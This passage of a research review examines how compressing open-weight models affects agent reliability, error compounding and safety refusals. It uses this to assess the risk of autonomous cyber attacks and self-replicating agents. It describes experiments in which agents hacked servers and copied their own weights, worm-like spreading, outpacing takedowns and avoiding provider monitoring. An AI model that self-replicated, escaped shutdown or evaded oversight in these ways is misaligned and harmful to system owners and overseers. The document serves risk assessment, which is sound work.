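| Final score | 66.7 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 71.3 |

The reminder, which listed the model's own tools, removed 95% of the 4-bit model's bad calls to the customer's tools, so the model had evidently not lost the ability to use its own. The 5.9-point gain in the final score is less certain. It was the only significant gain in 15 comparisons, with a p-value of 0.017, and chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 23% of the time. However, the gain appeared in the one version where the researchers expected it, which favours a real effect.

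The same prompt may have slightly harmed the Gemma MoE model. It cut the errors to about a quarter, but the score fell by 4.2 points at 4 bits and 2.6 at 16 bits, though neither fall was significant. Jang and colleagues also recommend constrained decoding that allows only the names of the agent's own tools. This would rule out the error, but they didn't test it. Constrained decoding wouldn't help with the typical retail error, because a wrong order number can still be well formed.

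### How small losses could add up

Errors can compound over an agent's steps as they can over a chain of thought, so a loss too small to notice on an ordinary benchmark could matter a great deal on a long task. Suppose that an agent completes each step with probability s, that the steps are independent, and that one failed step ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then sⁿ, and the length it completes half the time is

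n½ = ln(0.5) / ln(s).

The table compares an intact model that succeeds on 99.5% of steps with a compressed one that succeeds on 99.0%.

| | 99.5% per step | 99.0% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Success over 10 steps | 95% | 90% |
| Success over 100 steps | 61% | 37% |
| Success over 500 steps | 8% | 0.7% |
| Length completed half the time | 138 steps | 69 steps |

The compressed model keeps 99.5% of the original success rate on each step but completes tasks only half as long. For a small error rate e, the formula gives a length of about 0.69/e steps, so doubling the error rate roughly halves the length. The difference would also be hard to detect by testing individual steps. With separate samples, a gap of half a percentage point would reach two standard errors only after about 2,400 steps from each model.

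The telecom results contradict the assumption that one failed step ruins the task. Gemma 4 31B made about six calls per conversation with the repair prompt, which removed nearly all failures. If a task needs six calls and any failed call ruins it, the original error rates imply success rates of 27% at 16 bits and 6% at 4 bits, but the actual scores were 67% and 65%.

Recovery doesn't by itself remove the compressed model's disadvantage. If both versions in the table caught and corrected 90% of their errors, their half-success lengths would rise to about 1,390 and 690 steps, and the ratio would still be two. The ratio changes if compression makes recovery harder, or if it mostly adds errors that are easy to correct. In telecom, many of the added errors were probably harmless, because the agent could ask the customer to do what it had tried to do itself. Others occurred in conversations where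 the agent would have failed anyway.

Jang and colleagues report that, after at least one failed call, the agent recovered 55% of the time at both precisions, and they conclude that quantization didn't weaken recovery. But the 4-bit model also failed calls in conversations that the intact model would have completed without a failed call, and these conversations were probably easier on average. The 4-bit model could therefore be somewhat worse at recovering even though the rates are equal.

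The steps weren't independent either. If they had been, and each task needed six successful calls, about 3% of the intact model's conversations would have contained five or more failed calls. The actual figure was 11%. For the 4-bit model, the expected and actual figures were closer, at 32% and 38%. When failures cluster in a few conversations, more of the others have none, so success over a whole task falls more slowly than the formula implies.

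Within a conversation, the error rate was near zero in the opening turns, peaked in the middle and fell towards the end. Throughout, the 4-bit model's rate was between 1.3 and 2.0 times the intact model's, with no sign that the damage grew as the conversation got longer. But these conversations took only about 16 turns, so they are weak evidence about agents that work through hundreds of steps.

Neither Dong and colleagues nor Jang and colleagues measured how compression changes the length of task a model can complete, and Wang and Bagci tested only single function calls. The halving in the table is therefore calculated rather than measured. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) makes a related objection to studies that report only aggregate accuracy, which doesn't show what happens when each step depends on the state left by the last. A direct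 test would run the intact and compressed versions of one model on similar tasks of increasing length and find the length at which each version's success rate falls to 50%.

The closest substitute is a comparison of the two domains of τ²-bench. Telecom conversations are longer than retail ones, at about 16 turns compared with 11, and errors rose sharply only in telecom. Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that damage grows with the number of decisions in a task. But the comparison is weak evidence about length, because the error behind the rise was trying to call the customer's tools, and retail customers have none.

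## Which losses matter for dangerous autonomous use

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compress it and use it to run an agent, including one meant to do harm. This section covers agents that work for long periods without a human operator, for instance to carry out cyber attacks or to acquire computers and copy themselves onto them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself, including its weights and software, on other machines without human supervision.

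Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, note that earlier studies dismissed models small enough for one graphics card as too weak to be a serious threat of this kind. The losses from compression suggest a more general argument that it limits dangerous autonomous use:

1. The system must run on modest hardware.
2. A capable model loses important abilities when someone shrinks it to fit that hardware.
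3. The system needs those abilities.
4. Nobody can cheaply repair the losses.

None of the hacking and self-replication evaluations discussed below compares a model with a compressed version of itself, so the effect of compression on dangerous use is inferred from losses measured on ordinary tests.

### The need for modest hardware

An agent that copies itself is more limited by hardware than one that stays in one place, because each copy has to run on whatever machine it reaches. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a test server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. The table shows the results for open-weight models, which copied their own weights. It excludes runs in which the model refused, and each row is based on 25 to 48 runs.

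| Model | Graphics cards | Full control of the server | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122B MoE | Two 80 GB H100s | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5, 35B MoE | One 80 GB A100 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35B MoE | One 80 GB A100 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27B | One 80 GB A100 | 58% | 33% |

These servers were easy targets, with one planted weakness each, no defences, and enough memory to run the model. Air and colleagues note that few servers on the internet have suitable cards, and they expect that finding one that does would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that a gaming card costs about $2,000, compared with over $25,000 for an H100. A model that could run on a gaming card would have many more machines to spread to.

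An operator can also rent the hardware. At the prices that Air and colleagues give, an A100 costs about $730 to $1,460 a month, and two H100s cost $3,650 to $5,840. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But the owner of a rented machine can shut it down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a conceptual account of agents that rent their own machines, gives the condition for surviving this as

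λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

which means that new copies must start faster than other people shut the old ones down. Compression could help an agent meet this condition, because a smaller model copies faster and fits on more machines.

A self-spreading program doesn't need to run a model on every machine it copies itself to. Guan and colleagues built one that uses an open-weight model. Copies on machines with suitable graphics cards run the model, and copies elsewhere send their requests to those machines. In a sealed network of 33 virtual machines, the program gained administrator control of an average of 23 machines over seven days and copied itself to 20. In that experiment, a shared pool of graphics cards ran the model for all the copies. In a separate test with real cards attached to the target machines, the program installed itself and started the model in 69% of 32 attempts.

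Someone could also split a large model across several small machines. A 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits would fit on five 32 GB cards, but every new token would pass through all five in turn. If each transfer took 50 milliseconds, a 10,000-token chain of thought would take about 42 minutes, and losing any one machine would stop it. Neither study tested this arrangement.

Modest hardware therefore seriously limits only a system that must run its model on ordinary machines it has taken over, instead of attacking from a rented or stolen server.

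### What a model loses by fitting

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in data up to August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, an updated Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 71% on GPQA-Diamond and 53 on a general index from Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% and 52 about eight months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

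The estimate also depends on quantization. The gaming card has 32 GB of memory, which is too little for Qwen3-30B-A3B at 8 bits but enough at 4. If the benchmark scores are for the 16-bit model, the true lag is longer to the extent that rounding to 4 bits lowers them. The same problem affects the claim by Air and colleagues that their 27-billion-weight result is within reach of consumer hardware. At 16 bits that model needs about 54 GB, and they ran it on an 80 GB card.

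General benchmarks may also be a poor guide to how well a model can carry out cyber attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this directly on leading open-weight models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

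The gap was wider on a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, reaching about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether models stall because they lack the cyber skill for a particular step or because they can't sustain a long plan.

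Other estimates of the lag are broadly similar. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months on its general index since January 2026, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on external data. However, The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

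These figures are for open-weight models of any size, and the leading ones are too large for a gaming card. *The Desktop Frontier*, a conference talk by Osman (2026), predicts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will fit on one 32 GB card in roughly 18 months. If he is right, the cyber ability of Opus 4.6 will take nearly two years to reach such hardware. This is one speaker's forecast, but it suggests that Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months may be too short for cyber attacks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) predicts that any frontier capability will probably be widely available and unrestricted within a year, which is a stronger claim than its benchmarks support.

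A lag of this kind is not the same as a loss from compression. Most of it comes from the difference between large and small models, and 4-bit weights usually cost much less. The results of Air and colleagues suggest that progress between model generations can outweigh such a loss. Qwen3.6 gained full control of the server in 81% of runs, while the Qwen3.5 model with the same number of weights managed 36%. (The rise in working copies, from none in 25 runs to 4 in 31, could be luck.)

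A quantized model has probably completed the whole self-replication test. At 16 bits, the 122-billion-weight Qwen would need 244 GB, more than the 160 GB on its two cards. The weights that the agents copied came to about 119 GB, or 7.8 bits per weight, so they were almost certainly an 8-bit version. Without a 16-bit run for comparison, we can't tell how much the rounding reduced the model's performance.

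The premise also depends on what the compressed model is compared with. It may be worse than the intact model, but a gaming card can't run the intact model. The realistic alternative is a smaller model at 16 bits. Above a certain size, the compressed large model is usually better than that alternative, so compression gives someone limited to a gaming card a more capable model than they could otherwise run.

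### Matching the losses to the tasks

Evaluations divide long autonomous tasks into parts, which helps show where each loss would matter. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black and others (2025), covers obtaining resources and a model's weights, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts on 15 of its 20 groups of tasks. This measure is lenient, since a model that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

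The next table matches these parts, and those of the two hacking studies, to losses measured on ordinary tests.

| Ability | Where the system would need it | Measured on compressed models |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Knowing a particular software flaw | Early losses under pruning; large losses in very small models at the lowest precision |
| Long inputs | Using earlier results late in a task | Little loss at 8K tokens with 4-bit weights, but large losses at 128K |
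| Languages | Reading or writing to people in other languages | Small losses in large models at 4 bits, large ones in small models at 3 bits |
| Reasoning | Planning and working out why a step failed | Small losses with 4-bit weights, large ones at 3 bits on hard problems |
| Code and tool calls | Nearly every step | Code mostly intact with good 4-bit weights; more tool errors in some models |

Specialist knowledge is a plausible weak point. Guan and colleagues list it among the things single-GPU models lack, and describe cases where a model identifies a flaw but doesn't know how to exploit it. But the tests of compressed models covered trivia, capital cities and rare English words, so the effect of compression on knowledge of computer security is unknown.

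The ability to handle long inputs matters because an agent's record of commands and results keeps growing. Guan and colleagues found that small models can lose track of information they discovered earlier. In tests by Air and colleagues, many agents gained control of the server but failed to install the model, typically because the text outgrew the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or a file transfer took too long.

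On a 32 GB card, a 27-billion-weight model leaves about 5 GB for the KV cache when quantized to 8 bits per weight, and about 18 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version could therefore hold a longer record, if the context window allows it, but might be worse at finding things in it.

Losses in languages other than English probably matter least, because program code is the same everywhere and much technical documentation is in English. These losses could matter if a model had to deceive people or search their documents in a language it handles badly, but the two hacking studies didn't test this.

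The evidence on reasoning is less reassuring than the large losses on competition mathematics might suggest. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, imprecise execution was a bigger problem than poor planning. The agent correctly identified the weakness in 82% of attempts but gained administrator control in only 44%. In two thirds of the failures at that stage, it had chosen a suitable approach but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as a syntax error. In another quarter, it failed to locate the exact component with the flaw.

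Compression can damage precise execution. Coding errors like those of the layer-pruned models would probably stop a cyber attack just as they stop an ordinary program. But models with carefully chosen 4-bit weights kept nearly all of their coding ability. Heavy pruning and very low precision therefore damage the abilities the system needs, while the 4-bit quantization that most people would use damages them much less.

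Small losses could still compound over a long task. A good way to test this would be to run one model at 16, 8 and 4 bits on AISI's 32-step simulation, with the same software and limits, and see whether quantization makes it stall earlier. Short tasks that use the same skills would help show whether the model had lost cyber skill or persistence.

### Repairs and their costs

Lost facts are probably the easiest loss to repair, because a program can look them up. Guan and colleagues tested this with three machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training ended, so the model couldn't have recalled them. Given published information about the flaws, the agent gained administrator control in 41 of 67 attempts.

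This experiment used an uncompressed model, so any benefit to compressed models is inferred. The inference is reasonable for short documents, since Jin and colleagues found that pruned models could still use a passage in the prompt after they had begun to lose facts. It is weaker for long documents, where low precision does more damage. A badly damaged model may also choose poor search terms and miss the right document.

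Guan and colleagues also repaired other weaknesses with ordinary software around the model, which kept track of past results and handled routine operations. After they added tools for installation, the program copied itself in 88% of the cases where it had gained control. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what the model could have done alone. The engineering only has to be done once, because every copy can use the same software.

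A compressed model can also make up for lost reliability by retrying, which works well when success is easy to detect, as with logging in or starting a program. If an intact model succeeds on 44% of attempts, as in the experiment, and a compressed version succeeds on 35% (an invented figure), they would need an average of 2.3 and 2.9 attempts respectively, assuming the attempts are independent, so the compressed model would take longer but still eventually succeed.

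Real attempts aren't independent in this way. If each attempt had a 44% chance of success on every machine in the experiment, five attempts would have been enough for 94% of the machines. After a week, the program had gained control of only 70%, and its spread slowed as the remaining machines became harder. More attempts may not help on a machine that is too hard for the model.

Retries also cost more when someone is watching. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure has a probability d of alerting a defender who stops the attack. The chance of success before detection is

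P = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

| Chance that a failure is noticed | p = 44% | p = 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% | 84% |
| 50% | 61% | 52% |

If detection ended the whole operation and defenders noticed 10% of failures, the intact model would have about a 30% chance of taking over ten machines in a row, and the compressed model about 18%. A modest loss of reliability therefore matters much more against active defenders. The experiments by Guan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues had no active defenders, and AISI says its simulations also lack them. All three may overstate how capable small models would be against a well-defended network.

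Extra computation helps most when it produces separate attempts that a program can check. Making a single attempt longer helps less, because quantized models gain less from long chains of thought than unquantized models do.

Retraining on a single graphics card can restore some of the reasoning lost to layer pruning, and it is a one-time expense. Using better calibration text costs even less. When von Rad and colleagues replaced web text with mathematics and science problems, a pruned Llama's GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55%, recovering about 45% of the loss. The same change didn't significantly improve their quantized models. These repairs were tested on standard benchmarks, and there is no comparable evidence that retraining restores performance on autonomous cyber tasks.

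Finally, a small model could send its hardest problems to a larger one. This would be affordable, since AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on its long simulation cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a commercial provider can monitor requests and close accounts, and a system running entirely on its own weights avoids both risks. The operator could instead run a large open-weight model on a rented server. The server's provider could still shut it down, but the system would no longer need to fit its best model on modest hardware.

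The claim that repairs are too expensive is therefore weak for missing facts and for tasks that a program can check and repeat. It is stronger for retrieval from very long inputs and for attacks where a single mistake could alert a defender.

### Weaker refusals

Compression might also make a model more dangerous by weakening its refusals, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. Von Rad and colleagues measured this with a safety score that averages how well a compressed model retains the original's performance on three kinds of test: resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass refusals), refusal of openly harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless ones. A score above 100 means the compressed model did better than the original.

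| Compressed version | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, safety | Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning | Qwen 2.5 7B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 87 | 98 | 95 | 93 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 81 | 84 | 99 | 87 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 88 | 102 | 97 | 96 |
| Wanda, 50% | 40 | 101 | 79 | 77 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 48 | 101 | 76 | 78 |

The clearest example of the concern is Qwen with 4-bit GPTQ, which kept nearly all of its ability but scored only 87 on safety. Llama pruned with Wanda lost most of its reasoning but kept its safety score. Among the distilled models, the two Minitron students scored 84 and 86 on safety, and Low-Rank Clone scored 72.

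Across all 17 compressed versions, the rank correlation between retained performance and safety was −0.04. Ordinary benchmark scores didn't predict safety in this sample, though 17 versions of two models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Averaging can also hide part of the change in the combined score, because a model that refuses less often may do worse on harmful requests but better on harmless ones.

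A high safety score may not mean that the compressed model still refuses harmful requests. In Qwen, pruning in the 2:4 pattern damaged reasoning more than ordinary 50% pruning did, yet the safety scores were higher, at 89 and 92 compared with 77 and 78. Perhaps the more damaged models gave fewer harmful answers because they gave fewer useful answers of any kind. Testing this would require separate scores for how often a model agrees to harmful requests and how well it carries out the ones it agrees to.

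Weaker refusals probably make little difference to a determined attacker, because people with access to the weights can often remove refusal training. AISI reports that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open-weight models, and The Decoder reports the same of Kimi K3. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the open-weight models refused between 0% and 62% of first-stage runs, depending on the model.

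The change matters more to well-meaning users of compressed models. A company might test the original model's resistance to jailbreaks, then deploy a 4-bit version whose ordinary scores look the same. If an outsider can manipulate that version more easily, an agent with access to email or servers could carry out damaging instructions that the original would have refused. Von Rad and colleagues therefore recommend testing the compressed model's safety directly.
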